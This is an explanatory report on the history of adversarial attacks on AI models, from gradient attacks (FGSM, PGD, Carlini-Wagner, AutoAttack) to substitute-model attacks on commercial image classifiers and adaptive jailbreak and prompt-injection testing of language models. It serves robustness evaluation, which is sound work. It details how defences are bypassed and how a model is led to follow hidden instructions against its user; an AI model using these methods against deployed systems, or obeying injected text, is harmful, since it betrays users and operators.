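# How AI attack tools moved from model gradients to API-only probing

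## What an attacker can see of a model

Adversarial testing is the practice of searching for inputs that make an AI model fail. Early work on neural networks mostly assumed that the tester had the whole model, usually an image classifier, and could use its internal mathematics to find inputs that would fool it. These attacks relied mainly on the gradient, a list of numbers, one for each input value, giving how much the model's output changes when that value rises slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from 2014, needs only one gradient computation per image. Most tools for testing language models now don't use gradients. Scanners such as the open-source program garak typically send prompts to an endpoint (the network address through which a hosted model takes inputs and returns outputs) and examine the text that comes back.

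How much of a model a tester can see determines which attacks they can run, so it also affects how strong the evidence of robustness is when those attacks fail.

### Adversarial examples and their size

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, numbered AI 100-2. It defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Research on classifiers usually also limits the size of the modification. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form, in which a changed version x′ of a natural input x counts if the model gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number ε. Without the limit, the exercise would be trivial, because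 an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A model that then answered "dog" would have made no mistake.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a class that the attacker picked beforehand. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write both goals as a margin that the attacker has to push above zero:

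- untargeted: the highest probability among the wrong classes, minus the probability of the original class
- targeted: the probability of the chosen class, minus the highest probability among all the others

The targeted and untargeted goals are the same when a model has only two classes. With a thousand classes, the targeted goal is much harder, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but most untargeted successes land on a class the attacker did not choose.

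Researchers measure the size of a change to an input, or perturbation, mainly in two ways. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit of ε on an image means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, although all of them may change by that much at once. If an attacker shifts each value of a four-value input by 0.1, the L∞ size is 0.1 and the L2 size is 0.2. If the attacker instead shifts only one value, by 0.2, the L2 size is still 0.2 but the L∞ size doubles to 0.2.

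Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that neither norm describes what a criminal would care about. They defend the convention by arguing that it makes robustness a well-defined quantity, and that a model that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions.

A very small classifier makes these ideas concrete. It takes four numbers and computes a score:

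s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.2

The model outputs "positive" when the score is 0 or more and "negative" otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the output is "positive". An adversarial example for this input is a nearby point with a score below 0.

### Four levels of access

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge into white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or no knowledge, though they may be able to send queries) and gray-box (anything between). The black-box category is too broad for tracing the history of attack tools, because it covers attackers who receive very different replies to a query. For classifiers, Chen and colleagues split it into attackers who see probabilities and attackers who see only the predicted label. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar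 split for language models, between attackers who receive output scores and attackers who receive only the generated text. Together, these distinctions give four ordered levels.

| Level of access | What one query yields | The same query to the small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The output, every internal value, and the gradient | 0.8, with the gradient (2, −1, 3, −2) |
| Score | Numerical outputs, such as a probability for each class or each possible next word | 0.8 |
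| Label-only | The name of the winning class | "positive" |
| Text-only | A passage of generated text | No equivalent |

The amount of information drops steeply from row to row. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. One gradient gives the attacker a direction in which to change each of those numbers. One score query returns ten probabilities, and one label query returns only one of ten class names. The label doesn't show how close the attack is to succeeding. The small classifier, for example, returns "positive" at a score of 0.8 and at 0.01. Researchers call attacks that use only labels decision-based. HopSkipJump, introduced by Chen and colleagues, is one example.

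Text fits a little awkwardly at the end of this order. A paragraph holds more information than a class name, and an attacker may well be able to infer from a half-hearted refusal that a request came close. But a person or another model has to read the text and judge whether the last attempt was better than the one before, because text is not a number that can be compared directly.

The levels are also less separate than the table suggests. An attacker without the target's weights can compute gradients on a substitute model they control, then try the resulting input on the target. This is called a transfer attack.

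Attackers who lack information can partly make up for it with more queries, so the query budget, the number of inputs an attacker may send to the target, matters a lot below the white-box level. A tester with a private copy of the model pays only for computing time, but one who queries an endpoint is subject to the owner's rules. In 2019, Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, that each request to such a service cost money, and that an operator could treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. *Fair ASR* (2026) makes a similar case for language models, citing quotas, rate limits and the risk that a provider suspends the account. It counts only calls to the target, because they are the only resource that every black-box attack uses, and leaves out others, such as the computation needed to run a second model that writes the prompts.

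The usual measure of an attack's strength is the attack success rate, the share of attempted goals that the attack achieves within its budget, according to a stated judge. If an attacker tries 200 forbidden requests and the judge counts 50 successes, the rate is 25%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that this formula counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole budget. It proposes a measure that discounts each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. Most published results use the plain rate, so readers need to know the budget to interpret them. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), one attack on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 14% of the time with 5 queries per request and 31% of the time with 40.

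### Why evaluators want the strongest attack

A successful attack proves that a failure exists. A failed attack proves only that one method, with one budget, did not find a failure.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) put this into a formula in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define the adversarial risk, L, as the worst error that any permitted change to an input could cause, averaged over all inputs. Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, because that would mean checking every permitted change. Evaluators therefore run a particular attack f and measure the average error it causes, L̂(f), which can never be larger than L. Uesato and colleagues call the gap, L − L̂(f), the model's obscurity to that attack. It reflects the failures that f misses. A weak attack misses many of them, so L̂(f) is small and the model looks safe.

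A defence can be much less robust than its original evaluation indicates. Uesato and colleagues retested published defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks, including some that used no gradients. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation to below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to 0%. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images, fell only somewhat below its original 47%. The first two defences had scored well above adversarial training in the original evaluations, but it held up far better against the stronger attacks.

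Random testing does not solve the problem either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker will search for that input deliberately rather than sample at random.

An attacker with white-box access can do everything a label-only attacker can by ignoring the extra information, so real robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. However, some defences make the gradient useless by flattening it or adding noise to it, while leaving the adversarial examples where they were. This is called gradient masking. A standard gradient attack then fails, and the defence looks strong. Carlini and colleagues recommend running a gradient-free attack as well. If it does better than the gradient attack, something is wrong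 with the gradients, and the apparent robustness is probably false.

Masking is one reason evaluators want adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defence being tested. Running a well-known attack with its default settings is not enough, because its designers tuned those settings against older defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published defences, looked for a possible weakness in each, and built an attack around it, often by changing the quantity the attack tries to maximise. Vassilev and colleagues report that these attacks circumvented all thirteen defences.

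### What changes with language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't adjust it slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel. Someone who has the model's weights can still compute a gradient, but a small step along it lands between tokens, on an input that doesn't correspond to any text. Nasr and colleagues judged gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" in late 2025 and generally recommended methods that work directly on text.

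The limit ε on perturbation size disappears too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that with images, the right answer depends on the input, so the attacker must not change the input too much. With a dangerous request, the developer wants the model never to produce the harmful answer, whatever the prompt looks like. Any text of any length is therefore a legitimate attack, and researchers can no longer compare attacks at the same perturbation size. This also allows silly "attacks", such as pasting in harmful text and asking the model to repeat it, which technically produces harmful output but teaches the user nothing about the model.

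Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data the model will read, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them against its user's intent. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with a trusted prompt, and call the hidden-data version *indirect* prompt injection. From here on, this report follows Nasr and colleagues, who use "prompt injection" only for attacks that subvert the user's intent.

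Attacks on language models are also harder to score than attacks on classifiers. A program can score an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but a language model's answer is open-ended and has to be judged. Some early studies searched the answer for fixed phrases; most now ask another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless, and that an attacker can fool the judge just as they can fool the target. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

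*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack which generates many candidates will accumulate the judge's false positives. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attacker makes 40 independent attempts that all fail. The chance that the judge reports at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Part of any measured increase in success with more queries may therefore come from judging errors.

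*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recommends that evaluators define exactly what they are measuring before they compare the success rates of two attacks or two models. Testers who only want to show that a failure is possible don't need to do this, because one good example is enough. Hosted models are harder to compare because, as Rando and colleagues note, providers change them without announcing it and surround them with filters, so the same test a month later may be a test of a different system.

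Lacking a reliable automatic attack that takes little compute, many developers of defences have relied on static test sets, which are fixed lists of known attack inputs. Nasr and colleagues measured how misleading these can be. MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email. When Nasr and colleagues kept the same setting but let a search program rewrite its injections in response to the results, the rate rose to 96%. They broke twelve defences in all, most of them with success rates above 90%, where the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. They tested each defence on roughly the benchmark from its own paper, so the figures can be used to compare static and adaptive results for the same defence, but not to rank the twelve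 against one another.

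## Gradient attacks and the libraries that packaged them

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker with white-box access can instead leave the weights alone and change the input to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also computes the gradient for the input. The best-known gradient attacks differ mainly in how often they recompute that gradient and in whether they fix the size of the change beforehand or try to minimize it.

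### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a cheap alternative to the slow optimisation that earlier work had used. It is one line long:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, +1 or −1, so every input value moves by exactly ε and the change has an L∞ norm of ε.

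For the small classifier from the previous section, the correct answer is "positive", so the loss rises as the score falls. The gradient of the score is (2, −1, 3, −2). FGSM therefore lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂ and x₄, and each unit of ε reduces the score by 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 8. The score starts at 0.8 and reaches the boundary at 0 when ε = 0.1, where the input is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). A slightly larger ε gives "negative". Of the 16 ways to move all four values up or down by 0.1, only this one reaches the boundary.

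Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, FGSM shifts the output by ε·m·n. In the small classifier, that shift is 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so with weights of the same average size, an ε of about 0.00013 would produce the same shift. Many changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. Random noise doesn't have this effect, because its contributions mostly cancel.

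The attack worked well on the networks of the time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled those images, so this ε is not on the usual pixel scale. They then trained the MNIST network on FGSM examples, and its error rate under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size only lowered it to 86.2%.

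The linear explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in a region where the network behaves as a linear function, and found it false. The network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. Carlini and Wagner had earlier reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that, along the straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it, the target class's score correlated with position at above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, since a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight, but together they mean that a single long step can miss. Goodfellow and colleagues proved FGSM optimal only for a linear model with two classes.

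### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of the field. It has four steps:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
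2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Under an L∞ limit, this means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then start again from other random points and keep any success.

As a formula, with Π standing for the projection, each step is:

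xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

PGD does no better than FGSM on the small classifier, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.04 and the original input as the starting point, the total change to each input value is 0.04 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.12 after three. The projection cuts the last to 0.1, which is the change FGSM makes in one step. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so PGD can adjust its direction at each step.

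A search like this could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

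They then trained networks on PGD examples and attacked those networks. The figures below are robust accuracies, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The MNIST limit was ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 limit was ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
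| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

An ordinary MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy on clean digits dropped to 6.4% under FGSM alone, so the adversarial training made a large difference. An evaluator who ran only FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. Weak attacks also work poorly for training. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

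### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix ε and look for any failure inside it. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change δ that makes the model output a chosen class t. Stated directly, the problem is hard for gradient methods, because the condition "the model outputs t" is either true or false and gives no slope to follow. They replaced it with a function that falls smoothly as the attack gets closer:

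f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the raw class scores that a final step called softmax turns into probabilities. With κ = 0, f is positive while some other class leads and becomes zero once t has caught up. A larger κ demands that t win by a margin, which produces adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence. The attack then minimises a weighted sum:

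‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. The changes found with the best one were about a third the size of those found with the worst, which was the ordinary training loss that earlier work had mostly used.

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step, as PGD does, disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoided this with a change of variables, writing the altered image as

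x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searching over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a legal image: a w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The optimiser, a common one called Adam, can then move freely.

The constant c weights misclassification against keeping the change to the image small. If c is too low, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged, and if it is too high, the optimiser moves towards the target class with little regard to distance from the original. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that succeeds usually works best, so they used binary search to find it, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their tests, they ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each of 20 values of c, a total of 200,000 gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM.

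The small classifier shows why the search is necessary. There, f equals the score while the score is positive, and the pixel limits have no effect. At c = 0.04, the weighted sum is smallest at a score of 0.44, so the output is still "positive" and the attack fails. The solution first reaches the boundary when c is about 0.089. The input is then (0.411, 0.544, 0.367, 0.589), the nearest boundary point to the original in L2 distance. It is 0.8/√18 ≈ 0.189 away, compared with 0.2 for the FGSM point. But x₃ has moved by 0.133, more than FGSM moved any pixel, so each attack makes the smaller change under the norm it was designed for.

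Carlini and Wagner built versions of their attack for three norms and tested them against defensive distillation, a training method whose developers had reported that it cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. All three versions succeeded on 100% of the images, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average L2 change needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. On undefended networks, FGSM reached a random target class only 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10, even with no limit on ε. The new attacks were generally 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for the L2 and L∞ norms, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

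### CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

An attack with this many settings is easy to implement badly, and a bad implementation makes the model under test look more robust than it is. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) gave this as the reason for CleverHans, an open-source library of reference attacks, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. If every laboratory writes its own PGD, readers can't tell whether a high robust accuracy comes from a strong model or a weak PGD. To keep results comparable, the developers treated any bug fix that altered benchmark results as a breaking change, with a new major version number.

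In CleverHans, a user wrapped a network in the library's Model class, created an attack object such as CarliniWagnerL2, and called its generate() function to get the adversarial inputs. Researchers could set the confidence margin κ, the number of binary search steps, the iterations per step and the starting value of c as arguments, and no longer had to understand the optimisation to run it.

*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) instead measured the smallest change that fools the model, and its attacks tuned their own settings to find it. Even its version of FGSM tried different step sizes until one worked. Foolbox also connected to most of the deep-learning frameworks then in use, while CleverHans was built on one, TensorFlow. A third library, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), supported neural networks and other kinds of model, such as decision trees. It also included defences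 and tools to detect tampered training data (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*).

The main attacks in all three libraries required the caller to supply a model object that could return gradients as well as predictions. In ART, the basic classifier interface has a predict function, and white-box attacks need an additional interface with two more functions, loss_gradient and class_gradient. A caller who had the weights of a PyTorch network could supply these through a ready-made wrapper, but this was not possible with only the address of a commercial image-recognition service, which returns labels or scores.

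The libraries gradually made room for such users.

| Library | What a gradient attack needs from the caller | Attacks that need no gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 2.1.0 | A TensorFlow-based model in the library's Model class | SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs |
| Foolbox (2018 version) | A framework wrapper that returns predictions and gradients | Several score-based attacks; Boundary Attack and other decision-based ones |
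| ART 1.0 | A classifier with loss_gradient and class_gradient | ZOO, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump |

ART also gained a BlackBoxClassifier, which accepts any Python function that maps inputs to predictions, whether the function runs a local model or sends the input to a remote server. Foolbox offered a composite model that takes its predictions from one network and its gradients from another. A tester could use it to run a transfer attack or to attack a model that has no gradients of its own.

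ART has continued to add gradient attacks. Version 1.19.0 added one based on conjugate gradients, according to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0*. In June 2026 the latest version was still 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which counted about 27,700 downloads in the previous 30 days. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a serious vulnerability, rated 9.8 out of 10, in the way one component loads model files. It affects every version through 1.20.1.

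CleverHans is close to dormant. The software-security company Snyk rated its maintenance inactive, with no release in three years, and the open-source index ecosyste.ms listed April 2024 as the date of the last upload to its repository. Its final versions work with PyTorch and JAX as well as TensorFlow, but SourcePulse's *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab* lists the tested setup as Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, both from 2020 or earlier. Anyone using it on a current model may have to repair it first.

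### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation had defeated the older attacks without making the network much more robust. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the size of the logits. Their absolute values added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. Softmax turns the large gaps between such logits into a probability of almost exactly 1 for the top class. The gradient of the training loss became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero, and attacks that followed it made no progress. The Carlini-Wagner objective uses the logits directly, so the rounding did not affect it.

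This was gradient masking, and it turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed all nine were robust against white-box attackers, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation limits specified in each defence's own paper.

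They found three ways in which defences spoil gradients. The simplest is to put a step in front of the network that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each input of the small classifier to two decimal places before scoring it. A tiny change to the input then leaves the score at 0.8, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0) almost everywhere, and neither FGSM nor PGD can move the input. But the input (0.39, 0.61, 0.39, 0.61) still scores −0.08, which is "negative".

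Athalye and colleagues addressed this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get the output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. For rounding, the stand-in can return its input unchanged, since a rounded number is close to the original. This recovers the gradient (2, −1, 3, −2). They used a version of BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced that to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone.

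Other defences add randomness, so each gradient applies to a version of the model that will not occur again. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. It kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet under its developers' strongest attack. They considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced the accuracy to zero.

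The remaining defences run a long computation on the input before classifying it, which makes the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image, is one of these. BPDA cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%, in line with what Uesato and colleagues found. The only partial success was against Defense-GAN, a similar defence tested on MNIST, where the attack worked on 45% of images.

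The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for it.

An evaluator can look for symptoms of gradient masking without knowing its cause. An attack with no limit on ε should always succeed, because it can turn any image into plain grey. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. Success should also rise with ε, and PGD should beat FGSM. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where PGD finds none, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Athalye and colleagues warn that these checks may not catch every case.

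### AutoAttack

Such checks depend on the evaluator's skill and honesty, and the evaluator is usually the person who invented the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines got their evaluations wrong. They built AutoAttack so that anyone could run a test without setting any parameters.

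AutoAttack is built around Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size α throughout, and a poor choice can make a weak model look strong. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, twice the maximum permitted perturbation, to explore the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

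Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. They divided the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100, much as distillation did, changes neither the DLR nor its gradient with respect to the input. At logits of 500, 300 and 100, however, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of the ordinary loss to zero. Across 43 networks, Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss lowered robust accuracy to an average of 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best fixed-step PGD. Switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%, so the loss made more difference than the step rule.

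AutoAttack runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries

Square Attack is included in case a defence masks its gradients. The clearest case is a CIFAR-10 defence published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, which had 79.28% accuracy on clean images and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB broke no additional images. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with the ordinary loss and 32.34% with the DLR loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. An evaluator with full access to the weights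 but only gradient attacks would have put the model's robustness at well over one and a half times its true level.

In most other cases Square Attack was much weaker. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it left 53.10% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left 44.28%. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks. It left 88.56% accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, slightly lower than the 90.57% left by the gradient attacks. Their conjecture about PGD covered only attacks that use gradients, so this result does not refute it, but it shows that a network can resist PGD without being robust.

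Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. In 48 cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them and more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. No component could have done this alone, because each fell short of the best attack on some networks. The largest gaps were 12 points for Auto-PGD with DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss.

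Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not a conclusive one. It is a fixed procedure and does not adapt to each defence. For defences that use randomness, they had to modify it by averaging 20 gradients per step and leaving out the FAB attack.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 gradient attacks on nine networks under equal computing budgets and found Auto-PGD among the four that consistently did best. Each attack's score measured how close it came, across all perturbation sizes, to the best result any attack had achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% when run from the AdvLib library but 26% when run from ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss, and *AttackBench* (2024), an earlier account of the same benchmark, reports coding errors in several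 other libraries. Nine years after the release of CleverHans, which was meant to remove this doubt, a model's high robust accuracy could still be due to a weak implementation of the attack.

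## Attacks on hosted classifiers: substitute models and score estimates

An attacker who can only send images to a hosted classifier cannot compute its gradients. Researchers found two main ways around this. The attacker can train a substitute model to imitate the target and run a gradient attack on the substitute, or send many slightly different images and use the changes in the returned scores to work out how to change the image.

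### Training a substitute from labels

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can train a useful substitute model from the target's labels alone. They assumed that the attacker did not know the target's architecture or training data and had no large labelled dataset. The attacker instead creates images, sends them to the service and trains the substitute on the labels it returns.

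The choice of images matters a great deal. An image with M pixels and K possible values per pixel has K^M versions, so nobody can send them all. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but the substitutes did not learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like a real input. They got better results by starting from a few realistic images and letting the substitute suggest new ones:

1. Collect a small set S₀ of plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
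2. Choose a network that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every image in the set to the target and record the label.
4. Train the substitute F on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each existing one, add these to the set and return to step 3.

Step 5 uses the substitute's Jacobian, J_F, a table with one row for each class. Each row is the gradient of that class's output with respect to the input. If Õ(x) is the label that the target gave to image x, the enlarged set is

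S_{ρ+1} = S_ρ ∪ { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ }

Each new image is therefore a copy of an old one with every pixel value shifted by λ, in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for that label. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1. They wanted the substitute to learn where the target's decisions change, and labels for images shifted this way seemed the most informative.

Suppose the attacker is imitating the small four-input classifier and the substitute's gradient already has the right signs, (+, −, +, −). The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which the target labels "positive", then produces (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), whose true score of 1.6 puts it further from the boundary than the original. Reversing the sign of λ would produce (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), exactly on the boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute improved when λ changed sign every few rounds.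 After nine rounds it agreed with a neural-network target on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% when λ was constant. Their own explanation was that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range, where clipping spoils them.

The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. An attacker can reduce the total for ten rounds to 3,600 queries by running the first three rounds in full and then making new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round.

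### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on three commercial services that trained models for their customers. The first was MetaMind, whose digit classifier was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. They built a substitute from an initial set of 150 test images from the MNIST digit collection, and it classified only 81.20% of digits correctly. They ran FGSM on the substitute with ε = 0.3, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and sent the resulting images to MetaMind, which misclassified 84.24% of them. A second substitute started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

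A substitute evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier. In a further test on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least about as well as those from substitutes with 71.42%. Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the substitute's architecture has little effect, but their figures support this less clearly. At ε = 0.4, transfer rates for nine architectures ranged from 43% to 76%, and the substitute with the target's own architecture had the highest rate.

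For Amazon and Google, they compared two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a much simpler logistic regression model. The table gives the share of adversarial digits that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
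| 2,000 (with both refinements) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The attacker queries the service only to train the substitute. After collecting 800 labels, the attacker could produce 10,000 adversarial digits without contacting the service again. Logistic regression substitutes worked especially well against Amazon, whose documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression.

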